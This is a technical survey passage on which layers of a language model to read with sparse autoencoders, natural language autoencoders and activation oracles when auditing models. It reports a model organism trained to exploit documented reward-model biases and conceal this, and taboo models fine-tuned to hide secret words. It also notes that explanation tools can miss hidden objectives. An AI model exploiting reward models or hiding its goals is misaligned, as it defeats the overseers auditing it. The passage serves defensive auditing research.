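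| Layer of Pythia-1.4B (24 layers) | Top 50 features shared, usual SAE | Top 50 shared, with PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 68% |
| 12 | 8% | 92% |
| 23 (last) | 96% | No improvement |

The middle column exaggerates the last layer's advantage as a place for an SAE, because massive activations lower the scores at layers 3 and 12. These activations put most of the variance at those layers along one direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features whose other parts cancel out, and each run finds a different combination. Removing one such feature breaks the cancellation and harms the model, so the feature ranks as important. With the bypass, layer 12 is almost as reproducible as the last layer. Layer 3 still does worse, which may be a real effect of depth.

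Researchers can avoid the problem in existing SAEs without retraining them. In ten models, Delisle and Tan excluded every feature whose squared cosine with the first principal component was at least 0.01. This removed less than 4% of the features in each SAE, and the top 50 remaining features were shared at rates of 77.5% to 96%. All of these SAEs came from middle layers, so the rule may need adjusting for other layers.

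There is less evidence on whether features are easier to interpret at some depths. He et al. took random samples of 128 features from SAEs at layers 7, 15 and 23, and had GPT-4o rate how consistent the texts that activated each feature were. About 10% of the features had no recognisable pattern, but the study compared two types of SAE and did not compare the three layers. McDougall et al. scored features at four layers of Gemma 3 1B and found that rarely active features were slightly easier to interpret. If SAEs at two layers differ in how often their features are active, that alone may make their interpretability scores differ.

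The share of unused features is a poor basis for choosing a layer. The Qwen team reports a negligible number in almost all of its SAEs, which cover every depth. For Llama Scope, He et al. considered it satisfactory if about 10% of features were inactive over 100,000 tokens, and they rarely had trouble with features that were never used. If one layer has a much higher share, a training problem is a more likely explanation than a lack of features to find there.

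Standard benchmarks may not show which layer to choose either. *SAEBench* (2025) scores SAEs on tasks such as predicting a property from a few features, removing a spurious correlation, and making a model forget something. According to Delisle and Tan, its main result is that a better balance between reconstruction and sparsity does not reliably improve these scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, consider benchmarks on real language models too noisy to tell good SAE designs from slightly better ones. Small differences between layers would be just as hard to detect, so researchers comparing layers should train SAEs with several seeds at each layer and ignore gaps smaller than the spread between seeds.

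### What features represent at different depths

An SAE trained on the embeddings can only learn features of the token itself. The probing results and the J-lens suggest that features become more abstract towards the middle layers and then, in later layers, reflect what the model is about to write. This order is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from tools other than SAEs. Papers on SAEs tend to give individual examples of features, often from one layer.

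The best-documented examples of abstract features come from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, at 50% depth. He et al. started with a feature that was active in texts about historical events harmful to many people. The features with the most similar directions were about related subjects, including large wars, pandemics, climate change and financial crises. The wider SAE at the same layer also had a feature for Brexit, while the most similar feature in the smaller SAEs was about historical movements in general. Many different words can introduce each of these subjects, so an SAE trained on an earlier layer, where the model has not yet combined words into topics, would probably not find them in this form.

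When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the Qwen team ranked the active features by strength, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it by steering with the opposite of its direction. The model then answered in English. In another case, strengthening a feature for classical Chinese by steering with its direction made the model continue a modern story in a classical style.

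Many features also persist from one layer to the next. When McDougall and colleagues combined SAEs from several layers to initialise a larger model, they kept selecting features that represented roughly the same concept at different layers, so they had to add a step that skipped any feature too similar to one they had already chosen. Two SAEs a couple of blocks apart will therefore probably share many features. With a small budget, it is better to space the SAEs further apart.

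### Input features and output features

The texts that most activate a feature show what it responds to, but its effect on what the model writes may be different. Arad and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure these separately. They apply the logit lens to a feature's direction to list the tokens it should make more likely. The *input score* measures how well this list matches the feature's activations, and the *output score* measures how well it matches the effect on the model's text when they steer with the feature.

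Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. The tests covered only Gemma 2 models, SAEs on the residual stream, and steering with one feature at a time.

Output features are probably easier to find in late layers, since few blocks remain that could change what they contribute. However, the output score may be biased towards late layers. In early layers, the logit lens often gives tokens that have little to do with what the vector represents. An early-layer feature could strongly affect the output through later blocks and still get a low output score because its token list was meaningless. The output score is therefore safer for choosing between features at one layer than for choosing between layers.

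When steering fails, the problem may be a badly chosen feature rather than the layer. A common method, which the Qwen team also describes, compares each feature's average strength on texts with and without the target property and selects the features with the largest difference. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that using only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice for steering, and that features whose directions are close to a probe's direction often work about as well.

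In a more extreme case, Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing the activations of five of the 50 most important features. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, this never worked until they excluded the features aligned with the first principal component, after which it worked 32% of the time. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 64% with or without the exclusion.

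### Three layers out of 36

Suppose an auditor wants to know what a 36-layer chat model believes about its situation and what it plans to do, but can train SAEs at only three layers. If the auditor used Gemma Scope's three relative depths, they would train the SAEs on the outputs of the 9th, 18th and 27th blocks. The 9th block is at 25% depth, well before the workspace band in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which runs from 38% to 92%. At the same percentages, the band in a 36-layer model would extend from about the 14th block to the 33rd.

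Dividing the band into three equal parts and taking the middle of each gives the outputs of the 17th, 23rd and 30th blocks, at 47%, 64% and 83% depth. Every layer in the band is then within four blocks of an SAE. These depths are close to the last three of the four that McDougall and colleagues chose. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is a partial precedent. In a 36-layer Qwen model, it treats layers 18 to 23, counted from zero, as the later middle and uses an SAE at layer 21, the 22nd block.

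| Output of block | Features to expect | Sign that the layer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Topics, word senses, the kind of text | The current token alone predicts when most features are active, so the layer is too early |
| 23 | Judgements about the whole situation, intermediate results | A linear probe for such a judgement does clearly better several blocks away |
| 30 | What the model is about to write or do | The active features only repeat the model's most likely next tokens, so the layer is too late |

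The first check needs no labels. The auditor records how strongly each feature responds to each token in a large sample of text, then predicts each response from the feature's average for that token. If these predictions are accurate for most features at block 17, the SAE reveals little that the auditor couldn't see by reading the text. For the check at block 30, the auditor can compare the active features' token lists with the model's own predictions.

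The check at block 23 needs a labelled set, for example 100 conversations that are obviously tests and 100 that are real. It is best to run this check as a layer sweep before training any SAE. If the probes only become accurate after, say, block 26, the auditor should move the middle SAE later. The auditor should give the sweep more weight than the percentages borrowed from Claude.

The plan leaves out the first third of the model, which can contain the best layer for a task. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best layer for detecting a prompt injection was at 6% depth. However, an auditor who already suspects something this specific and has labelled examples needs only a probe, not an SAE. SAEs are more useful for finding things that nobody thought to label.

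### Wrong layer or rare concept

An auditor who finds no SAE feature for "this is a test" may have chosen the wrong layer. The feature may also be missing from the SAEs at every layer because the concept was rare in their training data.

The training objective explains why. Suppose a concept is present in a fraction p of tokens, and a feature for it would reduce the squared error by Δ each time. The feature also adds λ to the penalty each time it is active, so it lowers the average loss by

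p(Δ − λ)

This assumes that the feature doesn't overlap with others. The dictionary has a limited number of places, and training favours the features that lower the loss most. If a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens and reduces the loss by 0.1 each time, after the penalty, it lowers the average loss by 0.00000001. A trivial pattern that occurs once in 100,000 tokens and reduces the loss by only 0.002 each time lowers the average by twice as much, so it is more likely to get a place.

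The layer affects this somewhat, because Δ is larger where the concept has a strong direction of its own. But p doesn't depend on the layer, and in the example it differs by a factor of 100. The Brexit feature shows the effect of dictionary size with the layer held fixed. Someone with only the smaller SAE might have tried other layers, when a larger dictionary at the same layer was enough. The training data can matter too. Lieberum and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's SAEs did worst on a multilingual dataset out of the types of text they tried, and they suspect this is because the training data was mostly English.

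The auditor needs labelled examples and two kinds of probe to tell the causes apart. One is an ordinary linear probe on the activations. The other is limited to a few of the SAE's features. This second method is called *sparse probing*, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes it as a test of whether concepts align with small numbers of features.

| Probe on activations at this layer | Probe on activations at other layers | Probe on a few SAE features at this layer | Likely cause |
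|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | Poor | Wrong layer |
| Good | Good or poor | Poor | The SAE missed the concept or spread it over many features |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The model doesn't represent the concept linearly, or the labels are bad |

In the second case, a probe on the reconstruction error, x − x̂, can show whether the SAE lost the information. If that probe detects the concept and a probe on x̂ does not, the SAE failed to reconstruct the part of the activation that contains the concept. A larger dictionary at the same layer, or more training text containing the concept, is then more likely to help than another layer.

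Audits of chat models are especially prone to this problem, because conversations in which an assistant suspects a test are presumably rare in ordinary web text. Qwen-Scope's SAEs were trained on pretraining data, and even the SAEs for chat-trained Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* were trained on web pages. Gemma Scope 2 is a better starting point because McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned its SAEs for chat models on the models' own replies to users. But few of those users' prompts probably looked like tests, so an auditor should add test-like conversations to the SAE's training data before concluding from a missing feature that the model doesn't believe it is being tested.

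## Choosing the layer for a natural language autoencoder

An NLA's verbalizer can write any word, so it isn't limited to a dictionary that might lack an entry for a rare concept. But each NLA reads only one layer, which the researcher has to choose before training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually choose a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. When they audited a model with a hidden objective, explanations from NLAs at that depth didn't name the objective, but those from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint did.

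### How the training works

Training starts with activations from layer l of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run the model on snippets of ordinary text that stop at random points, copy the residual-stream vector at each snippet's last token, and scale it to length 1.

An unmodified copy of the target model, used as the AV, writes nonsense when given an activation because it has not been trained on layer-l vectors in place of token embeddings. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes each snippet by listing the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next, the last of which must describe the very end of the text. The AV learns to write this summary from the activation, and the AR learns to produce the activation from the summary. The FVE after this stage is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

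In the next stage, the AV writes a group of explanations for the same activation h, and the AR turns each explanation into a vector ĥ. Each explanation earns the reward

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the logarithm of the error first. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO then makes explanations that scored above the group's average more likely. The AV needs reinforcement learning because it outputs sampled words, and the error has no gradient through them. The AR can learn by ordinary regression, so it takes one gradient step towards h on the same explanations. A penalty for moving away from the AV's warm-start behaviour helps keep the text readable. Some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text even as their FVE rose.

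Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 500 iterations, each with 256 activations and eight explanations per activation, or about a million explanations in total. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

### What changes with the layer

The layer determines which activations the NLA learns to explain, and it also affects how they should be scaled for the AV. The AV multiplies the unit-length activation by a constant α before inserting it into the prompt. In the open models, α is much larger than the length of a typical token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested many scales on several open models and found that the AV is quite sensitive to α. Based on these tests, they recommend setting α to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer. Because residual stream activations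 get longer with depth, anyone who trains a second NLA at another layer has to set α again, or a poor scale could make that layer seem worse than it is.

They suspect that a large α helps because the vector then passes through the AV's early blocks almost unchanged, until it reaches blocks that can read an activation from layer l. If that is right, a deeper target leaves the AV fewer blocks to turn the activation into words. About half the model remains for a target at the midpoint, and about a third for one at two-thirds depth.

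By contrast, the AR gets deeper and takes more compute as l increases, because it consists of the target model's first l layers and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication and an added constant). The map turns the vector at the last token into ĥ. Cutting the model at layer l is natural because the first l layers produced h.

Compute is a weak reason to prefer an earlier layer. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AV has 71 billion parameters and the AR for layer 53 has 47 billion. An AR for the middle layer would have about 35 billion, making the pair a tenth smaller. Using a layer a quarter of the way through the model would make the pair a quarter smaller. Compute would probably fall by less than these fractions, because generating an explanation with the AV takes longer than reading it with the AR.

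The warm-start summaries don't depend on the layer, because Claude writes them from the text alone. A researcher can therefore use the same summaries to train NLAs at several depths. The drawback is that every AV first learns to describe the text and what comes next, even if the activations at its layer mostly represent something else. Claude is asked to describe what would help predict the next words, so the summaries probably suit later layers better than early ones.

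### Comparing NLAs at two depths

Suppose an NLA at layer 12 of a 36-layer model reaches an FVE of 0.6, and one at layer 24 reaches 0.7. The activations at layer 24 may be easier to put into words, or the AR there may extract more information from the same words because it has twice as many blocks. We cannot distinguish these two explanations using the FVE, and the different variances at the two layers are a separate problem for the comparison.

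The depth of the AR could also change what the AV writes. Training rewards the AV only for words that help the AR, so the AV gets no reward for including information the AR can infer. A deeper AR can probably infer more. For example, if an explanation mentions Dallas and a question about the capital of its state, a deep AR might add the representation of Texas even though the explanation never mentions Texas. The reader would then miss an intermediate step that the reconstruction contains.

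To control for this, a researcher could give both NLAs an AR with 24 blocks. The AR for layer 12 would then have 12 more blocks than the part of the model that produced its target, and its affine map might have to undo some of the changes those blocks make. Bazzani and Mossing tried a similar setup for another purpose, training ARs to rebuild layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 as well as layer 24. They rebuilt the layers either all from the AR's layer-24 output or each from the AR's matching layer. Neither version clearly improved the NLA's scores over rebuilding only layer 24. These results don't suggest that the AR's depth matters much, but they are only weak evidence about NLAs trained for an early layer alone, because all of these NLAs still had to rebuild layer 24.

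It is simpler to compare the explanations themselves on questions with known answers. The AR may still have influenced the explanations during training, but its ability to fill gaps no longer raises the score.

### The two-thirds convention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLAs for their main comparison of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at two-thirds depth. The NLAs they released for open models, which kitft, in *NLA Models*, lists on Hugging Face, come from similar depths:

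| Model | Layer in the NLA's name | Blocks up to that layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | 54 of 80 | 68% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 | 42 of 62 | 68% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 21 of 28 | 75% |

The layer numbers in the names count blocks from zero. *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, the model card of an independent reproduction, describes an NLA for layer 18 whose AR has 19 layers. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* builds its AR for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B from layers 0 to 20.

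In their description of the method, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the layer "middle-to-late" but don't explain why they chose one two-thirds of the way through the model. A blog post by an outside commentator, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, suggests that activations at this depth already carry meaning but are not yet close to the model's output. This explanation is consistent with the workspace band in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the band is so wide that the same argument would also support a layer at 50% or 80% depth.

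A little direct evidence favors later layers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports results for a verbalizer trained on six layers of Qwen3-4B, from layer 3 to layer 33. The middle-to-late layers did slightly but consistently better, and layer 27 of 36 did best. However, the scores measure the output's word and character overlap with a reference text, so a layer that scores well could still be the wrong place to look for a model's motives.

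Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the layer may limit their results. Training improved their Opus 4.6 NLA by only 3 percentage points on a classification test, and one possible reason they give is that the chosen activation lacked the relevant information. They also mention a badly placed layer as a possible reason that steering to change a rhyme worked only half the time.

Other researchers have mostly kept to the convention. Bazzani and Mossing read layer 24 of 36, and the Qwen3-1.7B reproduction used a layer chosen because it was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe a public interface with one NLA each for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and invite contributions so that researchers can compare NLAs from different layers. Nearly all published NLA results therefore come from 67% to 75% depth. These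 results show that NLAs can work at those depths, but not that NLAs work better there than at other depths.

### The reward-model audit

The clearest evidence that the choice of layer matters comes from a model organism that Marks and colleagues designed. It is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to get high ratings from *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters.

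The organism first trained on synthetic documents about an invented paper attributed to the University of Oxford, *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models*. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The organism then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

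To win the auditing game, an auditor must discover that the model knows these biases are documented and exploits them. Noticing a symptom, such as chocolate in an omelette, is not enough.

Two earlier results shaped the design. Bricken and colleagues had found that an AI agent could win using an SAE trained on the organism's own data, but not using one whose training data lacked the synthetic documents. Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint, and no such features at later layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an NLA and a new SAE at that earlier layer. They trained both only on generic text, which did not include the Oxford documents. But the NLA started as a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained some knowledge of those documents.

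Before running any audits, they applied the NLA to nine prompts. Some were general, such as "What is your hidden goal?", and others were likely to trigger a quirk, such as a request for a three-ingredient omelette. They read the activation at the token that introduces the assistant's reply, because Lindsey and colleagues had often seen reward-model features there. The explanations mentioned reward-model bias more often as training went on, and some named the Oxford study.

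NLAs trained at two-thirds depth often mentioned the organism's individual biases but not reward models. Someone who used only this conventional layer would have seen a list of odd preferences without the idea that connects them.

For the full audit, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the organism, used whichever tools it had, and submitted a report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original auditing game. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that the researchers had adjusted until the resulting grades agreed with those of two human graders on 22 reports.

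According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents with the NLA won 12% to 15% of the time when they had no access to the training data. Without an NLA, agents won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The benefit depended on what else the agent could search:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the SAE |
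|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| Only the first-stage documents | No gain | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Wins rose | No reliable gain |

With only the first-stage documents, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. With all the data, it mostly searched the second-stage data, apparently because it assumed the misbehaviour came from there. The NLA helped agents connect the quirks to their common cause but did not help them find significantly more quirks.

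A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for an NLA, given that an earlier study of the same organism helped guide the choice of layer. The rubric was also more generous than the one Bricken and colleagues used, because it gave credit for evidence from the model's internals. It gave the same credit for SAE evidence, so this does not explain why the NLA did better than the SAE.

The SAE failed in almost the same way as the later NLAs. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. It failed because its training data lacked the concept, not because of the layer, since Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias at that same layer. An auditor who finds the symptoms but no common cause therefore can't tell from this alone whether to change the layer or the tool.

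### Why the later NLAs missed it

The information may no longer have been readable at two-thirds depth, which would fit Lindsey and colleagues' failure to find a feature there. Or it may have stayed in the residual stream in a weaker form.

A weaker signal could be enough to keep the concept out of the explanation. Suppose the model writes a vector for reward-model bias just before the midpoint and never changes it. If the residual stream then grows by 4.5% per block, as in GPT-2 XL, it is about 1.4 times as long eight blocks later. After scaling to length 1, the concept's share of the squared length has halved. An explanation has room for only a few paragraphs, and it may use them for the recipe and the next sentence instead, because describing those now rebuilds more of the activation.

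Alternatively, the deeper AR may not have needed text that mentioned reward-model bias. If it also started as a copy of the organism, it might have added the representation of that bias itself when given text about chocolate in an omelette. This is speculative, because the AR at the midpoint had the same knowledge but fewer blocks to use it in, and nobody has measured the difference.

An experiment that requires no new training could narrow this down. A researcher could take the later NLA's explanations, add a sentence that links the behaviour to known reward-model biases, and run them through the AR again. If this improves the reconstructions more than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length does, the activations contain the information and the AV's explanations omitted it. If it doesn't, the information may be absent, or the AR may already have filled it in without the added sentence.

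Chance may also have contributed. Mentions of reward-model bias rose sharply about halfway through the training of the midpoint NLA and then fell, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cannot explain why. If mentions vary this much within one training run, they could also differ between two runs at the same layer. The researchers compare only two depths in the main text, so those results don't show how quickly the concept fades, or whether an NLA at 40% or 55% depth would have done even better.

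The comparison makes one objection less likely, which is that the AV recognised the chocolate and supplied the story about reward models from memory. It could have done so because the NLA started as a copy of the organism. But if the NLAs for later layers started from the same copy, they had the same memory and did not produce the story, so the activation at the earlier layer presumably contained something that prompted it.

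### A good score at the wrong layer

An auditor could not have learned from the FVE that two-thirds depth was a bad choice. The FVE measures how well an NLA reconstructs the activations at its own layer, so it does not drop when the NLA omits a concept that is easy to read only at another layer.

Šekrst and Geld describe the general problem by dividing an explanation into a part that identifies the activation and a part that describes what it does. In their example, the first part is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account of the activation's purpose, would hardly change the score.

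In the later NLAs' explanations of the organism, "a recipe with unrequested chocolate" may identify the activation well without giving the reason for the chocolate. The midpoint result suggests that choosing the right layer can partly solve this problem. At a layer where the model represents the reason as a strong direction of its own, mentioning the reason helps to rebuild the activation, so training rewards it. This is an argument for choosing a layer where the model represents the cause of a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Šekrst and Geld's objection still applies, because even at the right layer the explanation can show that the concept is present, but not that it makes the model add the chocolate. They also point out that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden objectives and strategic deception, the cases for which auditors most want the tool.

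What an NLA writes also depends heavily on its warm start. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's code. For one of them, they asked Claude to write false summaries on purpose. They then had another Claude model judge how many of the NLAs' claims fitted the text:

| Summaries for the warm start | FVE of the AR from Claude's summaries | FVE after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
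|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs started from the same model, read the same layer and ended with almost the same FVE, but one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. So if two NLAs at different layers disagree, their warm starts could be the cause, unless the researcher used the same summaries for both.

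Reinforcement learning removed content that was useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, that sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 iterations. However, false claims about the text survived.

Much of the score may come from a small part of the explanation. In these NLAs, the last of the three paragraphs describes the final token. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work in which removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two had little effect. An NLA they trained to write only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. Information about the whole situation, such as a hidden objective, would more naturally go into the first two paragraphs, which barely affect the score. This was one small model at 75% depth, and the balance may differ in other models or at other depths. At an early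 layer, the final token probably accounts for even more of the activation, which is a reason not to choose a layer much earlier than the middle.

### Choosing without an earlier finding

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew where to look because someone had already studied the same organism. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar model doesn't know which concept to look for, so they can't run an ordinary layer sweep with a probe for the hidden objective.

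The auditor could, however, run a sweep on a substitute. For example, they could teach another copy of the model an invented fact and a few habits that follow from it, then train probes at every layer to tell whether the fact is relevant to a prompt. The layers where the probes are most accurate would be a reasonable guess for the real fact. This takes some work, but it comes closest to what Lindsey and colleagues' finding provided. It also gives the auditor a test case with a known answer for any NLA they train later.

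The J-lens doesn't need labels or a guess about which concept to look for. The auditor could apply it at every layer to prompts that trigger odd behaviour, and look for words that the text doesn't explain. If "reward" or "bias" ranked high from 40% to 55% depth and then disappeared, the auditor would know to train the NLA in that range. Finding no such words would mean little, because the lens misses much of what activations contain.

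A third option is to train two NLAs, one at the usual depth and one slightly before the midpoint. In a 36-layer model, these could read the outputs of the 24th and 17th blocks. For a model the size of Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning for both would take about 1,150 H100-hours. Cost is hardly an obstacle for small models. The model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* reports that training the low-budget NLA in *Exploring generalization in NLAs* cost about $25 in total and took nine and a half hours on one H100. That NLA was trained on explanations written by Anthropic's layer-20 NLA, which may favour what is readable at layer 20, so summaries written from the text would be safer for training an NLA at another depth.

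Auditors may not have to repeat this for every version of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions, although they did not study this carefully. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on 12 taboo models, made by fine-tuning four base models to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The base models' unchanged NLAs named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. A set of NLAs at two or three depths could therefore serve many audits of the same model family. But a base model's training data includes the word "ship" and nothing about the Oxford study, so its NLA might fail to name the study even at the right layer. For knowledge that fine-tuning introduced, starting the NLA from the model under audit is safer, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

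If an auditor has only the NLA at two-thirds depth, they can apply it to activations from earlier layers, though it was not trained to read them. If the explanations keep naming separate quirks but never a reason for them, as happened in this audit, an earlier layer and a different tool are both worth trying.

To compare two NLAs, the auditor should run both on the same prompts and token positions and count how often each mentions a theme that the text doesn't already contain. Themes are a better basis than details because, according to Zhang and Turner, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details were. The win rate in full audits is a much less sensitive measure. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 13% from one of 3% would take about 110 audits with each NLA, whereas nine prompts were enough to show a difference between the two depths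 in the explanations.

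## Choosing which layer to feed a trained verbalizer or oracle

An auditor who already has an NLA or an activation oracle can give it activations from other layers without training anything. The answers will probably be worse at some depths, because the layer may not contain the information in an easily readable form or the explainer may not have learned to read that layer. If the layer lacks the information in that form, the auditor should read another one. If the explainer can't read the layer, the auditor has to train it further or use a different tool.

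### Missing information or an unfamiliar layer

Karvonen and colleagues saw such a drop when they asked their oracles yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether a headline was about China. The oracles did about equally well at the three depths used in training (25%, 50% and 75%), but much worse at 0% and 10%. Karvonen and colleagues suspect the drop occurred both because early layers contain less of the relevant information and because the oracles had not been trained on them.

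At 0% depth, missing information could explain the failure by itself. In the tests on new kinds of questions, the oracle received the activation of a single token near the end of the text, and at that depth the activation contains little about the other words. By 10%, both causes are possible.

The simplest way to tell them apart is to train a linear probe on the same question, using the same tokens, at the layer where the oracle fails. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains the information and the oracle failed to extract it. A probe is a fair comparison because *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles trained on one narrow task could consistently match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

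The auditor should score the probe and the oracle the same way. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83. It answered "no" to nearly everything, but its relative scores for "yes" and "no" still separated the two kinds of text well. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the layer was the problem.

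If the probe fails too, the layer may still contain the information in a nonlinear form. The auditor can then train a fresh explainer on that layer alone, with the same data and number of steps as the old one. If the fresh explainer answers well, the old one had not learned to read the layer. If it also fails, the layer probably doesn't contain the information in any usable form. For Qwen3-8B, this training would take about 10 GPU-hours, as the original oracle did.

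A cheaper experiment is to translate between layers. Suppose an oracle works at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B but fails at layer 4. The auditor runs ordinary text through the model, fits an affine map that predicts each token's layer-18 activation from its layer-4 activation, and gives the oracle the predictions:

ĥ_18 = A h_4 + b

A map like this cannot add information about the text or compute anything nonlinear, such as the XOR of two properties. If the oracle now answers correctly, layer 4 already had the information, but in coordinates the oracle couldn't use. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence, because the fit favours high-variance directions and may lose a low-variance one that matters.

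An explainer can also fail at a layer it was trained on. For *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva made versions of Qwen3-8B that hid one of five words, and trained oracles on their activations at layer 18. They then asked different oracles to name the word from the same kind of activations:

| Model whose activations the oracle had trained on | Hidden word named |
|---|---|
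| Unmodified Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A version hiding a different word | 71% |
| A version hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for the versions that gave hints freely and had trained only on the word game. The layer was the same each time, so the drop from 94% to 35% must come from the oracles. The last oracle probably learned to ignore the hidden word because the word was present throughout its training, whatever the question was.

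Linear probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly at this layer, but they could have done so by recognising the fine-tuned version, because activations from the same versions appeared in both the training and the test data. Training the probe on three of the four versions for each word and testing it on the fourth would give stronger evidence.

Bersia and Gaintseva also tried a method that needs no training. They subtracted the unmodified model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and applied the logit lens to the difference. The hidden word ranked high when the model was giving hints, but in some refusals and off-topic replies it ranked barely higher than with shuffled labels. The model's behavior when the auditor copies the activations can therefore matter as much as the layer.

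### Testing every layer of four models

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran the most complete layer sweep of activation oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*. They used taboo models, which hint at a secret word without writing it. At every layer of four models, they tested 20 secret words with five prompts each, or 100 samples per layer. The oracle received the activations of the prompt's last 10 tokens and had to name the word.

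| Target model | Layers where the oracle could often name the word | Best layer | Accuracy at the best layer | Accuracy at the best trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9–32 of 36 (25–89%) | 28 (78%) | 50% | 47% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 37–58 of 64 (58–91%) | 51 (80%) | 38% | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | About 24–50% depth | 13 of 42 (31%) | 33% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31–59 of 62 (50–95%) | 40 (65%) | 56% | 53% |

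The good ranges for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B don't overlap, so no single depth would have worked well for all four models. All four oracles had trained on layers at 25%, 50% and 75% depth, but only the 75% layer was in the good range for Qwen3.6-27B, and only the 25% layer for Gemma-2-9B.

Choosing the wrong trained depth can make an oracle useless. Torrielli and colleagues report that the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named the secret word in 6% of cases at 50% depth and in 41% at 75% depth. An oracle given no activations could get at most 5% right, because its input would be the same for all 20 words. An auditor who read the middle layer, as is usual, would have concluded that the oracle, or the whole method, didn't work on this model.

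By contrast, going from the best trained layer to the best of all layers gained only 3 to 5 points. With 100 samples per layer, the standard error is about 5 points, and the best of 36 or more layers will look better than it is by chance, so the real gain may be close to zero. Trying all the trained depths is worth the effort, but there is little reason to search the layers between them.

The accuracies depend heavily on the prompts. For Qwen3.6-27B at 75% depth, Torrielli and colleagues give 41% in one place, 35% in the sweep, and 23% in their main test, which used 100 prompts and three ways of asking the oracle. All three are far above 6%, so choosing 75% depth over 50% is safe. But a difference of 10 points between two papers is weak evidence about their layers if the prompts differed too.

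The oracle had trained on 50% depth as much as on 75%, so a lack of training on that layer can't explain the 6%. The kind of training may still partly explain it. The training questions were about ordinary text, so the oracle could have learned to read topics at that layer without learning to read secrets. Torrielli and colleagues describe the better layers as the ones where the word is readable, but they measured this only with the oracle, and a probe might find the word at an earlier layer.

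Faulty activations can also make a layer look bad. Torrielli and colleagues found that one fast implementation of attention on Qwen3.6-27B produced activations whose cosine similarity with the correct ones was only 0.87 to 0.97. The generated text did not change, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

### Oracles that know more than they write

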